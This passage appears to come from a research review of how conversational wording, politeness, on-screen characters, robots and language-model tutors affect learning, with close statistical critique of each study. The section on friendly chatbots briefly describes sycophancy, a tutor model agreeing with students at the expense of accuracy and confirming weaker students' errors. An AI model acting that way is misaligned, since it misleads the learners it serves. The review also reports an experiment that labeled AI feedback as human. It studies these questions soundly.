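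These preferences were a poor guide to learning. In the high school lightning experiment, students who read the conversational text tended to want a more formal one, although they had done better than the students who read the formal text. A designer who relied on a satisfaction survey would have chosen the worse text for these high school students. Students who wanted a more formal text also scored higher on transfer whichever version they read, so the complaints came disproportionately from people who found the lesson easy.

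Brom and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to Czech schooling, in which teachers are more formal and dominant than in American schools. As support, they asked another 138 Czech students how they would like a computer tutor to phrase its instructions. "Press the Enter button" scored around 4 out of 5 in the formal form of address, while "Do you want to press the Enter button?" scored below 2. American students in an earlier study had rated direct orders like the first as the least polite option.

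The comparison is suggestive, but the Czech students rated what they would like, while the American students rated what was polite. A student could find an order impolite and still prefer it from software.

There are other reasons to doubt that culture explains the difference. Czech high school students went through much the same school system as Czech university students, yet their results with the lightning lesson pointed the other way. Brom and colleagues consider whether a recent school reform explains this, but they prefer the explanation that students with more general scientific knowledge have less need of a friendly guide. They found that pattern only after looking through the data, and it did not clearly recur with the wastewater lesson. A simple division between English and other languages doesn't explain the difference either. Of six German-language studies in their review, four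 found a benefit, one found none and one found that the effect depended on what students already knew.

The replications also had no American group studying the same remade animations, so the results fit two explanations equally well. Conversational wording may work better in the United States, or the early American experiments may have overestimated how well it works anywhere.

### Lessons about illness

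Conversational wording can also lower scores. The clearest warnings come from lessons that tell healthy students about "your" disease.

Kühl and Zander (2017), in *An inverted personalization effect when learning with multimedia*, taught students the symptoms of brain haemorrhage in either formal or conversational wording. They expected that people would not want to relate such material to themselves. In both experiments, the formal version led to better transfer. Their explanation was that the word "your" would make students anxious and use up working memory. Anxiety rose during the lesson, but by a similar amount with either wording, and students reported more mental strain with conversational wording in only one experiment.

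Zander, Wetzel and colleagues (2017), in *Underlying Processes of an Inverted Personalization Effect in Multimedia Learning*, then looked for avoidance in students' eye movements. In a lesson of about seven minutes, 37 German students read six slides about brain haemorrhage that referred to either "the" brain or "your" brain. The formal group again scored higher on transfer, averaging 8.28 against 7.32 (*d* = 0.39). With so few students, the difference was not significant, and the confidence interval runs from a large disadvantage for conversational wording to a small advantage.

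The gaze data showed a clearer difference. Students with the conversational text looked at the pictures less often and more briefly, and spent more of their attention on the text. In an earlier study that used a harmless lesson about the weather, conversational wording led students to examine the pictures more. Zander and colleagues interpreted the reversal as a sign that students avoided the unpleasant images. But students avoiding an unpleasant lesson might be expected to skim the text too, and these students looked at it for longer. They may have been puzzled by sentences that described the haemorrhage as their own.

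Kühl and Münzer (2021) found that students spent less time on a conversational lesson about the same disease, particularly when the researchers had first put them in a sad mood. This fits the avoidance explanation better, but Kühl and Zander had found no difference in study time.

In 2024, Cavichioli Gomes Almeida and colleagues set out to separate distressing medical content from other medical content. They preregistered the study, meaning they publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The lesson was about type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. One part covered hormones, treatment and medical devices, and the other covered emergencies, amputation and death. A pilot study with 40 people confirmed that readers found the second part more threatening and disgusting.

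The final analysis covered 139 German university students. Each studied the lesson's neutral and distressing parts in one style, either formal or conversational. Each part had about 270 words and three pictures. The two styles differed only in articles and pronouns. For example, the conversational version used "your insulin therapy" instead of "insulin therapy". The researchers predicted that conversational wording would help students with the neutral part and hinder them with the distressing part.

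Conversational wording lowered transfer scores on both the neutral and the distressing part. Scores on the neutral part averaged 5.53 with formal wording and 5.04 with conversational wording. On the distressing part, they averaged 6.05 and 5.64. The overall difference was significant (p = 0.029). Retention scores, anxiety, mental strain and study time were almost identical in the two groups. Motivation was slightly lower in the conversational group, but not significantly so.

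The result is a serious problem for the claim that "your" helps with any neutral topic, but it is less solid than the preregistration might suggest. The raw differences are only about 0.2 standard deviations on each part, and groups of 70 would normally need a difference of about 0.33 for a significant result. The effect became significant after the researchers adjusted for what students already knew about diabetes. The adjustment is reasonable, because prior knowledge strongly predicted transfer, but the conclusion depends on it. The researchers had also predicted a benefit for the neutral part, so the general harm was not a hypothesis they had set out to test.

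A check on the wording also failed, because the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the language had addressed them personally and whether it was formal. The researchers suspect that students misunderstood the questions, perhaps by taking "formal" to mean "free of slang". If students really didn't notice the difference, social agency theory can't explain the result, because it depends on learners feeling that someone is talking to them.

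Cavichioli Gomes Almeida and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that "your type 1 diabetes" is false for nearly everyone who read it. A healthy student may think "but I don't have diabetes" and lose a little concentration, or decide that the lesson is meant for someone else. This would explain why the neutral part suffered as much as the distressing part, and why the results differed from those for anatomy lessons, since everyone who reads about "your lungs" has lungs. If so, fear may have had little to do with the results of the haemorrhage experiments.

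The explanation came after the results and still needs to be tested. A study could give the same diabetes lesson to patients, for whom "your insulin therapy" is true, and to healthy students. Conversational wording should hurt only the healthy students if the problem is the inaccurate "your", but it might hurt the patients even more if the problem is the disease itself.

The diabetes study is also not a reason to dismiss the rest of the literature. Cavichioli Gomes Almeida and colleagues list several recent studies, mostly too new to be in either meta-analysis, and report that most found a benefit for material that isn't distressing.

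### From a one-minute script to hours of tutoring

The lungs experiments show that changing a dozen words in a one-minute narration can improve transfer, at least for some students and some lessons. But an AI tutor may talk with a student for an hour at a time, week after week, and the benefit seems to shrink well before then.

In the 2013 meta-analysis, the clearest limit on the effect was the length of the lesson. Studies longer than 35 minutes found small effects that were not statistically significant. Brom and colleagues later reviewed the longer studies one by one, including some that taught in languages other than English:

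| Lesson | Length | Effect of conversational wording on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Programming in C++ | 40 minutes | No overall difference |
| Ecology, with an on-screen character | 50 minutes | Formal wording did better |
| Chemical calculations | About an hour | No overall difference |
| Historical reasoning | 2.5 hours | No overall difference |
| Brewing beer | 2 to 3 hours | No overall difference |

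The 35-minute figure is a line that researchers drew between groups of studies, not a point at which the effect stops, and those studies differed in much more than length. The C++ lesson was in English, but most of the students were native speakers of Malay or Mandarin. Many students in the chemistry study may not have been native English speakers either. The conversational version of the brewing simulation added a story about a family brewery, so any harm from the story could have hidden a benefit from the wording.

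Another long study suggests that conversational wording can harm learning even when students are engaged, by drawing their attention to an example and away from the principle it illustrates. Son and Goldstone (2009) taught signal detection theory, a general method for analysing how people tell a real signal from noise, through the example of a doctor diagnosing leukaemia. Students learned less from a conversational version that put them in the doctor's place. According to the explanation recounted by Brom and colleagues, students who imagined being the doctor drew on what they knew about medicine when the test called for the abstract principle.

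Length itself could weaken the effect of conversational wording. Students may be mildly surprised when a computer addresses them as "you", but only for the first few minutes. A long lesson also gives them other reasons to try, such as an interesting problem or an upcoming test, and these may outweigh a small social cue. And if the wording helps only at the start, a test on the whole lesson will dilute the gain. For example, a benefit that lasts for five minutes of an hour-long lesson would affect perhaps one question in twelve.

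Ginns and colleagues found no substantial difference between lessons that set the pace and lessons that let students control it. This doesn't support another suspicion about short animations, which is that they exaggerate the benefit because they run at a fixed pace. The reasoning behind that suspicion is that a student who loses concentration for ten seconds of a one-minute animation misses a sixth of it, so even a slight boost to attention could raise the score a good deal, whereas a student with a tutor can ask for the explanation again.

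Tutoring differs from these lessons not only in length but also in interaction, since even a formal tutor answers the student's questions and comments on the student's work. A student who gets such replies hardly needs the word "your" to feel addressed, so changing the pronouns may add less than it does in a narrated animation. Schneider and colleagues instead expect interaction to strengthen the effect. The botany game gives their view some support, because it was interactive and its conversational version improved both retention and transfer, but that version also added a journey and a mission.

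Another limit is that students in the Czech and diabetes experiments took the test in the same session as the lesson, typically within minutes. The wording could matter more on a delayed test, if the extra effort led to a more lasting understanding, or it could have no effect.

To separate the effect of length from everything else, researchers would need to write one long course in both styles and test different groups after five minutes, an hour and several weeks. They would also need about 400 students per version, far more than 16, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. All four Czech experiments combined had fewer students than that. Few laboratories can recruit that many people for a course, but a company with an AI tutor could easily vary the wording for thousands of students at once.

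## Polite, expressive and embodied tutoring software

Tutoring software has to point out mistakes and suggest next steps, and politeness theory predicts that such remarks will threaten a student's face. Tone could therefore matter more in tutoring than in a lesson with a fixed script.

Most experiments on polite tutors used intelligent tutoring systems, which need no language model. These programs store the steps of each problem, check the student's latest step against the expected one, and select a prewritten hint. Experimenters can therefore change a hint's phrasing while keeping its content much the same.

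### How a direct hint becomes a polite one

A chemistry tutor might give the direct hint "Convert the units of the first item now" or the polite one "Let's convert the units of the first item". Both describe the same step, but the polite hint drops "now" and presents the step as something the student and tutor will do together, so it sounds less like an order.

Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Experimental Evaluation of Polite Interaction Tactics for Pedagogical Agents*, started from recordings of a skilled human tutor who was helping students use a factory simulation. They sorted the tutor's phrasing into eight types, including these five:

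| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct order | "Now set the planning methodology." |
| Joint goal | "We should set the planning methodology." |
| What the tutor would do | "I would set the planning methodology." |
| What the student could do | "You could set the planning methodology." |
| Open hint | "What about the planning methodology?" |

The researchers then asked 47 students to rate example sentences for each kind of face, from 1 (very impolite) to 7 (very polite). This gave every sentence pattern one score for showing approval and another for leaving the student free to choose. The experimenter set a target for each score, and the software used the pattern that came closest. Both targets stayed at the minimum for the direct group but varied at random between moderate and high for the polite group, so polite-group students saw a mixture of questions, suggestions, joint goals and praise.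 If the polite group learns more, the experiment can't show which of these helped.

Some polite hints also give less help. "What about the planning methodology?" leaves the student to work out that it needs to be set. This could improve learning by making students think, or hold back those who can't work it out, but politeness wouldn't be the cause of either effect. The chemistry pair avoids this problem because both versions name the step.

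### The factory and Arabic experiments

The main factory experiment, by Wang and colleagues, used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person does part of the work that students attribute to the software. A human tutor watched the student's screen from another room and chose when to help and what to help with. The software phrased the help, and an animated character delivered it in a synthetic voice. Students spent an average of 36 minutes on the simulation and then took a test on how to use it.

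The 20 students in the polite group averaged 19.45 points, and the 17 in the direct group averaged 15.65 (p = 0.040). The difference is a *d* of about 0.70, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from just above zero to about 1.4. The analysis leaves out 14 of the 51 students who took part. Some of them may have been in a pilot study, and the researchers removed others because of technical problems, extreme personality scores or a high ability to do the task alone. With a p-value this close to 0.05, a few different decisions about whom to exclude could have made the result non-significant. Removing students who could manage alone also means that the estimate applies to people who needed the tutor.

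The hidden tutor may also have biased the results. The politeness settings were on the tutor's screen, so the tutor could have known which version a student had and helped the polite group slightly more. Wang and colleagues report that the tutor was equally attentive to both groups, but fully automatic software would have removed this doubt.

The same paper divides the students in eight ways to see who benefits most. Politeness made a significant difference among students who had no engineering background, who said they preferred indirect help, or who received at least 20 messages from the tutor. It made no significant difference among students outside these groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that politeness matters more when students find the task hard and rely on the tutor.

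That may be true, but the comparisons are weak evidence for it. Since the polite group did better overall, some of the larger subgroups were likely to show a significant difference, and the small groups left over were likely to miss one. The averages for the leftover groups can be worked out from the published figures:

| Students | Polite average | Direct average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
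| No engineering background (28) | 18.8 | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Engineers (9) | 21.4 | 20.8 | 0.7 |
| 20 or more messages (26) | 18.2 | 13.8 | 4.4 |
| Fewer than 20 messages (11) | 22.3 | 20.0 | 2.3 |

Only five engineers had the polite tutor and four had the direct one, so one unusual student could change the result. Politeness also seems to have helped the students who received few messages, about half as much as it helped the others. But 11 students are too few to show whether that difference is real.

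Grouping students by the number of messages causes another problem. Random assignment makes the polite and direct groups similar at the start, but the tutor's wording could affect what happens during the lesson, and therefore the number of messages. The paper's groupings by whether students liked the tutor and whether they wanted to work with it again have the same problem.

There are fewer independent factory experiments than publications about them. In the first paper, 11 male engineering students scored about the same on easy questions with either tutor, but the polite group did somewhat better on difficult ones. These students appear to be part of the later sample of 51. A 2008 journal article by Wang, Johnson, Mayer and others appears to describe the same experiments.

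In a separate test, Wang and Johnson compared polite and direct feedback in Tactical Iraqi. The software gave feedback automatically, with no hidden tutor, as text beside a still picture of a character. Overall quiz scores averaged 7.08 in the polite group and 6.56 in the direct group. The polite group scored higher on spoken answers (5.08 to 3.64, p = 0.037) but lower on multiple-choice questions (1.92 to 2.68), though the multiple-choice difference was not significant.

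Wang and Johnson emphasize the spoken questions because they are harder and closer to real conversation. That is a sensible reason, but with three types of question, a common correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.017. The scores also mix speed with accuracy, because each person took the quizzes for the lessons they had covered and got a point per correct answer, so someone who covered more lessons could earn more points. The study did not replicate the earlier finding about students who prefer indirect help, but its questionnaire on that preference was too unreliable to test the idea well.

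Cameras recorded the learners over both days of Arabic training. Wang, Johnson and Gratch (2010) used software to measure facial movements in 46 of the recordings (*Facial Expressions and Politeness Effect in Foreign Language Training System*). From the first day to the second, the movement that raises the corners of the mouth decreased in the polite group and increased in the direct group (p = 0.041). The researchers suggest that as people get to know a tutor, they need less politeness and value efficiency more. This is plausible and would matter for an assistant that someone uses every day. But the cheek movement that usually accompanies a genuine smile showed no such pattern, and the study tested several facial movements at only two points in time.

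### Chemistry in the laboratory and the classroom

Bruce McLaren of Carnegie Mellon University tested these ideas in real courses with software that taught stoichiometry, the calculation of how much of each substance a chemical reaction uses or produces. McLaren, Koedinger and Yaron describe the early results in *Studying the Learning Effect of Personalization and Worked Examples*. In two studies in 2006, with 63 and 60 students, conversational wording made no significant difference to learning. Mayer reviewed the first and suggested that the wording might not be socially engaging enough. The team switched to polite wording, and in a third study, with 81 students, the polite group learned more, but the difference was only marginally significant.

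Students in every version of the first two studies learned a good deal. McLaren and colleagues suggest that the tutoring itself, with its hints and corrections at each step, may have had such a large effect that any effect of the wording was hard to see. They also point out that most of the earlier successes came from laboratories, and that classrooms are less controlled.

McLaren and Mayer then ran a laboratory study and a classroom study with the same tutor in early 2009. Students received polite or direct hints, as either text or speech in a friendly human voice, and took one test immediately afterwards and another a week later (McLaren, *How Much Assistance is Needed for Discovery Learning?*). McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer reported the laboratory results in *A politeness effect in learning with web-based intelligent tutors* (2011) and the classroom results in *Polite web-based intelligent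 tutors* (2011).

| | Laboratory | Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Students | More than 100 at the University of California | 132 at high schools in the eastern United States |
| Low prior knowledge, immediate test | Polite better (*d* = 0.78) | No benefit from politeness |
| Low prior knowledge, a week later | Polite better (*d* = 0.51) | No benefit from politeness |
| High prior knowledge, immediate test | Direct better (*d* = −0.47) | No benefit from politeness |
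| High prior knowledge, a week later | Direct slightly better (*d* = −0.13) | No benefit from politeness |

A plausible explanation for the laboratory pattern is that beginners need the hints, and friendly wording may keep a discouraged student going. Someone who already knows how to convert units gains little from "Let's convert the units" and may find it patronizing. Researchers have seen similar reversals with other teaching methods, where support that helps beginners hinders more advanced students. Brom and colleagues also suspected that Czech students with more scientific knowledge needed a friendly guide less.

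The evidence for a reversal is inconclusive. If the students divided evenly, each combination of knowledge and wording had about 25 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the immediate gain would then run from about 0.2 to 1.35 for beginners and from about −1.0 to 0.1 for advanced students, so the advanced students may not have been harmed at all. There is better evidence that the effect differed between the two groups. The difference was 1.25 standard deviations on the immediate test, about three times its standard error, but 0.64 a week later, which could easily be chance. The project's two stated hypotheses were that polite hints would work better than direct ones and that spoken polite hints would work best. Neither mentioned prior knowledge, so the pattern needed a new study to confirm it.

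The classroom study did not confirm the benefit found in the laboratory. With about 33 beginners per version, it had almost a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as 0.78, but less than a 40 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4. The result is therefore good evidence against a benefit as large as the one in the laboratory, but weak evidence against a moderate one. First estimates from small studies are often too high, so a moderate effect would not be surprising.

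Differences between the two settings could also matter. A university student in an experiment may have little reason to care about stoichiometry, so a pleasant tone might add some motivation. A high school student in chemistry class also has a teacher, classmates and perhaps a grade to think about. "High prior knowledge" probably meant something different in the two studies too, since a high school student who knows more chemistry than their classmates may still know less than a university student.

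In the classroom, politeness did seem to help the students who made the most errors. McLaren and colleagues treat errors as another sign of low prior knowledge. A more direct explanation is that students who make more errors see more corrections, which is where politeness theory predicts the largest effect. But errors, like the number of messages in the factory experiment, occur after the wording could have affected students. If blunt hints led some students to guess carelessly, those students would join the high-error group only in the direct version, and the two high-error groups would no longer contain similar students. Because the researchers had already tried one definition of a weak student and found no effect, the second result is best treated as an idea for another experiment. That experiment could randomly assign harder problems to some students, so that they would see more corrections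 for reasons unrelated to the wording.

Lin, Raković and colleagues (2024) noted that few studies had examined whether dialogue-based tutoring software needs to be polite. Their own study, *On the role of politeness in online human–human tutoring*, covered more than 14,000 tutoring dialogues between people.

### Characters on the screen

Many tutoring programs include a pedagogical agent, an on-screen character that guides the student. Interest in these characters grew after a 1997 study by James Lester and colleagues, in which an animated insect called Herman the Bug helped students learn about plants. Lester's team called this the "persona effect". Later results were mixed, and several experiments suggested that the benefit came from the character's voice and that its moving image added little.

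The reviews agree that programs with a character tend to work somewhat better than programs without one. *How Effective are Pedagogical Agents for Learning?* (2013) combined 43 studies with 3,088 participants and found a small benefit for learning. The largest analysis of school students is *Virtual Characters Help K–12 Students Learn and Improve Motivation* (2025), which appeared in the *Review of Educational Research*. Zhang, Jaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Pedagogical agent design for K-12 education*, gave its averages while it was still under review:

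| Outcome | Average effect (*g*) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.42 | 70 |
| Motivation | 0.48 | 47 |

Here *g* is *d* with a small correction for sample size. Both averages were statistically reliable and fairly large for education research. The gain in learning was nearly as large as the gain in motivation. This is hard to reconcile with the view in *The design of motivational agents and avatars* (Baylor, 2011) that a human-like character generally has little direct effect on learning but could have a huge effect on motivation.

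These averages do not show that making a tutor seem human improves learning. The studies behind them compare having a character with having none, and a character often comes with other features, such as hints, questions or a voice. Zhang and colleagues found that school students learned more with human characters than with no character, but also more with non-human ones, which included a dog and a drone. The benefit may therefore come from what the character does rather than from seeming human. Only four of the reviewed studies compared human with non-human characters directly, and their results were mixed.

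The analysis of school students also could not show which designs work best. Student age is one of the few factors that several reviews have examined, and their findings disagree. The 2013 analysis found a larger benefit for school students than for older ones, while two later reviews found no significant difference between age groups. *Designing and Learning With Pedagogical Agents*, which examined 17 earlier reviews, found small benefits for learning and motivation but no basis for recommending how to design a character for a particular course.

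Zhang and colleagues tried to fill this gap with 44 studies that compared one character with another. School students often had a clear preference for characters close to their own age, and in two studies they preferred characters of their own ethnicity. These preferences did not reliably lead to better learning. Learning was more closely tied to what the character did. Students tended to do better when characters explained things, asked questions or helped them plan and check their work, much as they would with a human teacher.

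Prior knowledge also mattered here, but differently than in the chemistry laboratory. In two studies by the same research group, students who knew little learned more when an animated character drew attention to the relevant part of the screen. The character neither helped nor harmed students who knew more. Pointing shows beginners where to look, which may help them whether or not the character seems friendly.

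The review also includes an experiment on tone of voice. Students under a heavy mental load did better on multiple-choice questions with a neutral character, while those under a light load did better with an enthusiastic one. This fits the distraction account, since an excited voice takes attention that a hard task needs. However, most of the study's simple comparisons were not significant, so the finding depends on the combination of tone and load.

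Schroeder and Adesope, in *A Systematic Review of Pedagogical Agents' Persona, Motivation, and Cognitive Load Implications*, concluded that learners may like having a character, but that its image may not be necessary for the effect on their feelings. If so, a text or voice tutor without a face could have much the same motivational benefit.

### Adding a physical robot

A robot on the desk is a stronger social cue than a picture on the screen. *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors* (Ackermann, Henke and colleagues, 2025) compared the two among students from two German secondary schools. The students spent an hour with Betty's Brain, a program in which they learn a subject by teaching it to a virtual pupil. A robot tutor gave hints every ten minutes. For 29 students, the robot was only an on-screen character that gave its hints as text. The other 27 also had a physical robot,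 which spoke and gestured.

| Average | On screen only | With physical robot | *d* for the physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, first half | 1.76 | 2.06 | 0.33 |
| Enjoyment, second half | 1.59 | 1.72 | 0.13 |
| Task performance | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| How sociable the tutor seemed | 4.34 | 4.39 | 0.04 |

Ackermann and colleagues analysed the data with four statistical models, each including a different aspect of how human-like the tutor seemed. The gain in early enjoyment was significant in two models and narrowly missed significance in the other two. Enjoyment showed no significant gain in the second half, which suggests the novelty wore off. The robot did not significantly improve performance, and students with the physical robot did not see the tutor as more human-like.

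The confidence interval for performance runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. The groups also differed at the start despite random assignment. The analysis accounted for the robot group's lower grades in German but not for its larger share of boys. Boys did better on the task, so this imbalance may have made the robot look more useful than it was. The study measured performance as progress in the program while the tutor was giving hints, so it doesn't show what students could do alone afterwards.

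Surprisingly, students who saw the tutor as more sociable made less progress, whether or not they had the physical robot. A student whose sociability rating was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.35 standard deviations lower on performance, after adjustment for enjoyment, German grade and the presence of the robot. Ackermann and colleagues suggest a tutor that seems too sociable may distract students.

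They acknowledge that the cause could also run the other way. The tutor adjusted the detail of its hints to students' performance and emotions, so a struggling student may have received more help and so judged the tutor to be more sociable. Among the 11 engineering students in the first factory test, those who scored higher were also less likely to feel that their relationship with the tutor had grown. The researchers thought this might be because students who relied less on the tutor learned more. Neither study assigned students to a more or less sociable tutor. An experiment that made the same robot chatty for some students and reserved for others, with identical hints and an unaided test at the end, would show whether sociability itself lowers scores.

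## Language-model tutors compared by tone, identity and chat format

That experiment should be easy to set up with a language model, because one line in the system prompt can make a tutor chatty or reserved. Few researchers have run it, and even fewer have then tested people without the tutor's help to see what they had learned.

The effect of tone is harder to isolate with language models than with prewritten hints. A language model writes each reply afresh, so a prompt for a friendlier teacher may also produce longer answers, different examples or easier questions.

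### Friendly and unfriendly tutors

In *The Effects of Embodiment and Personality Expression on Learning*, Sonlu, Bendiksen and colleagues (2024) recruited 210 people online to talk to a tutor built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Each person picked whichever of six topics they knew least about, such as string theory or blockchain, and asked at least five questions. For half of them, the system prompt described an extroverted teacher and told the model to "give friendly and polite answers". For the other half, it described an introverted teacher and asked for "short and unfriendly answers". Because the second prompt changed the length of the answers as well as their tone, either could explain any difference between the groups.

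In each half, a third of the participants had only text and a synthetic voice. Another third also saw an animated person who moved the same way regardless of personality, and the rest saw one whose posture, gestures and face matched the personality. Everyone then rated how much the tutor helped them learn, how well designed it was and how engaging it was.

The friendly tutors scored higher for engagement (*d* ≈ 0.43), but ratings of learning and quality didn't differ significantly. Having a body made no significant difference to any of the three. Similarly, students in the 2013 meta-analysis of reworded lessons found conversational lessons friendlier but didn't reliably rate them as more helpful.

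The study had no knowledge test, and the researchers told participants that they weren't measuring knowledge. In written comments, 80 of the 105 people with a friendly tutor said they had learned something new, against 69 of the 105 with an unfriendly one. Sonlu and colleagues take this as a sign that the friendly personality improved learning. But a gap of that size could easily be chance, and the friendly tutor's longer answers gave people more to report. The comments also show that the tutors differed in length as well as tone. One participant complained that the friendly tutor padded its replies with "flavor text", and another said the unfriendly tutor's replies were too brief to teach more than the basics.

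A tutor can also show warmth by responding to a student's mood. *MathBuddy* (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) describes a maths tutor that guesses how students feel from their messages and, through a webcam, their faces. It tries to motivate students who seem unhappy and challenge those who seem engaged. Thirty people used the tutor both with and without this feature. They generally gave higher ratings with it, and their positive facial expressions lasted slightly longer (1.14 seconds on average against 0.93, p = 0.046).

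Kar and colleagues present the longer expressions as evidence that empathetic replies improve learning, though longer expressions can't show that. Participants took multiple-choice tests before and after, but the paper's main text doesn't report the scores. The tutor was also bad at reading moods. When participants checked its guesses, they disagreed with about 43 percent of the negative ones, so it must often have consoled people who weren't upset.

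The paper's headline result, a gain of "a massive 23 points", comes from a different test without students. A scoring program compared the tutor's replies with reference replies in 327 stored conversations. It rated the tutor's reply better 59 percent of the time when the tutor had no information about emotions and 82 percent when it did. When the teaching prompt was more detailed, the figure was 46 percent with or without that information. The gain may therefore have more to do with a weak starting prompt than with empathy.

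*Charm-bots*, by Molina, Lum and colleagues, describes a planned study with no results yet. It appears in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on learning engineering. The researchers will have 34 students ask ChatGPT about chemistry and about vague medical symptoms, half using a friendly version and half a neutral one. They will measure trust and the intention to keep using the chatbot, but not learning. With 17 people in each group, the study will probably detect only a very large difference, of about one standard deviation. Because students will ask their own questions, the researchers won't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they will have trouble telling whether any extra trust is deserved.

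Molina and colleagues call the friendly style "sycophancy language", but a tutor can be friendly without being sycophantic. Sycophancy, which involves agreeing with the student at the expense of accuracy, is the more obvious threat to learning. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) explains why the harm could fall mainly on weaker students. If a model's feedback follows the student's own earlier answers, it gives useful confirmation to a student who is mostly right but confirms the errors of one who is mostly wrong. The paper also notes that there is little empirical research on how this happens in real multi-turn conversations.

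Two experiments did test learning. In *Effects of Personalization in Large Language Model Tutors on Cognitive Load* (Karerwa, Rolon-Merette and colleagues, 2026), 40 people studied three mathematics topics and took a short quiz after each. Some had a tutor that adapted its tone, style and explanation structure to their answers on a learning-style questionnaire. Quiz accuracy didn't differ significantly, but pupils dilated less with the personalized tutor. Because pupils widen with mental effort, Karerwa and colleagues conclude that this tutor was less taxing.

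Whether saving effort is good depends on what kind of effort people saved, which pupil size can't show. A lesson should spare students the work of untangling a confusing explanation, but not the work of making sense of the mathematics. Social agency theory predicts that a more social tutor will make students try harder, which if anything should widen their pupils. But this study is a poor test of that theory because it changed tone and tailoring together. Forty people are also too few to rule out a modest difference in quiz scores.

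*When Warmth Hurts Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment, which compared four versions of an AI tutor by varying its sociability and its "agency" separately. Sociability improved retention and agency improved transfer, but the two together impaired transfer. This experiment is also the hardest to evaluate, because the short conference abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes and doesn't explain what the sociable tutor did or what "agency" means. Studies usually need many participants to establish that two helpful features become harmful in combination. The sociability result also differs from the lungs experiments, where conversational wording improved transfer and left retention unchanged.

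Of these five projects, only Wang and Deng's separates a sociable manner from other features and also reports a test of what people learned. This is very little evidence for deciding how sociable an AI tutor should be, which every developer of one has to do.

### Believing that the tutor is human

A tutor's identity is easier to isolate than its tone, because an experimenter can change the label and nothing else. Morris and Maes (2026) did this in *Same Feedback, Different Source*. Their 148 participants, none of them advanced programmers, followed an online tutorial on making pictures with code and submitted their code for feedback at four points. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the feedback from the same prompt, with the same mix of encouragement and correction.

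One group saw the feedback after 5 seconds, labeled as coming from an AI. A second group saw the same label but waited 60 seconds. A third group also waited 60 seconds, but its feedback was labeled as coming from a human teaching assistant. The second group was included because people expect a human to take longer, and earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of identity from the effect of waiting.

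Of the 50 people whose tutor was labeled "human", 23 didn't believe the label. Morris and Maes excluded them from the main analysis, as planned. The remaining 27 spent 28 percent more time on the tutorial than the AI group with the same delay (*d* = 0.61, p = 0.013), but this difference was not significant at the study's threshold of 0.01, which was adjusted for multiple tests. Their programs were not significantly longer or more complex.

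The people who doubted the label spent less time on the tutorial (*d* = −0.70) and wrote less complex code (*d* = −0.77) than those who knew they had an AI. About a quarter of the doubters said they had only skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10 percent in the other groups. Morris and Maes suggest that people lose motivation when they think someone is deceiving them.

That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because the researchers didn't assign people to doubt that the teaching assistant was real. They asked about belief after the tutorial, when people who had lost interest may have been more willing to say it was fake. Believers and doubters were similar in age, coding experience and attitudes to AI, but they could still have differed in patience.

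Leaving the doubters out also makes the human label look better than it was, because the AI groups presumably included just as many sceptical or easily bored people, and the analysis kept them in. With the doubters included, the believers' gain in time and the doubters' loss almost exactly cancel out, and average code complexity is roughly 0.2 standard deviations lower with the human label than with the AI label at the same delay. These figures are more useful to anyone considering putting a person's name on automated feedback, since they can't choose who will believe it.

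The evidence for an effect was stronger for the delay than for the label. Among people who knew that the feedback came from an AI, those who waited 60 seconds wrote more complex code than those who waited 5 (*d* = 0.55, p = 0.008). Morris and Maes think the wait may have given people time to reflect. Two participants thought the delay was a software fault.

However, program complexity doesn't measure learning. The score counted features such as shapes, colours and loops in programs people wrote while receiving feedback, and no one had to write a program without feedback afterwards. Morris and Maes describe an older experiment by Lipnevich and Smith that comes somewhat closer to measuring learning. College students improved their essays after detailed feedback, whether they thought it came from an instructor or a computer.

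*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* describes a follow-up in which some students discounted the computer's praise because they assumed it praised everybody. The paper's own participants, 27 beginners in computer science, had similar doubts. They each practised explaining short Python programs in plain English, for about half an hour each with a "human" tutor and an "AI" tutor. The same researcher played both tutors.

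| Median rating | "Human" tutor | "AI" tutor | Maximum | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection with the tutor | 19 | 16 | 24 | 0.038 |
| Enjoyment | 11 | 10 | 12 | 0.048 |
| Support for the student's autonomy | 29 | 27 | 36 | 0.079 |
| Feeling of competence | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0.805 |

None of the differences were statistically significant at the researchers' threshold of p < 0.0125, which accounted for four comparisons. The clearest pattern was in students' sense of connection, with one of the largest gaps on the statement "The tutor cares about me". In interviews, 11 students questioned whether an AI could offer real care or connection. One objected to the AI tutor's "haha" because it obviously wasn't laughing. Others didn't mind, and one who had lacked confidence at the start said the AI's compliments had made them feel able to succeed.

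Five students felt more pressure or anxiety with the "human" tutor, although some of them said it made them try harder. One didn't want to bombard a person with questions but was happy to send the AI several messages at once.

The label also changed what students wrote. Nine were chattier with the "human". Seven explained more to the AI because they expected it to miss anything left implicit, while three explained less and let the AI organize their thoughts. These differences could affect learning, since explaining one's reasoning tends to improve understanding, but the study did not test learning.

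One student opened the "human" session with "I'm ready for my first problem o captain my captain". The tutor kept to the script and didn't play along. The student found this annoying, and said it was less frustrating to suppose the tutor was an AI. People may expect more warmth from a human and be more disappointed without it. That would narrow the gap between the "human" and "AI" labels in a study where the tutor has to behave identically under both.

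The researchers didn't check whether students believed the labels, and several said that the "human" sounded like an AI. If about as many students doubted the label as in Morris and Maes's experiment (46 percent), the ratings understate the effect of a convincingly human tutor. For the first ten students, the tutor also knew which role they were playing. The researchers then hid this by using a single account name, and the tutor's behaviour didn't clearly change.

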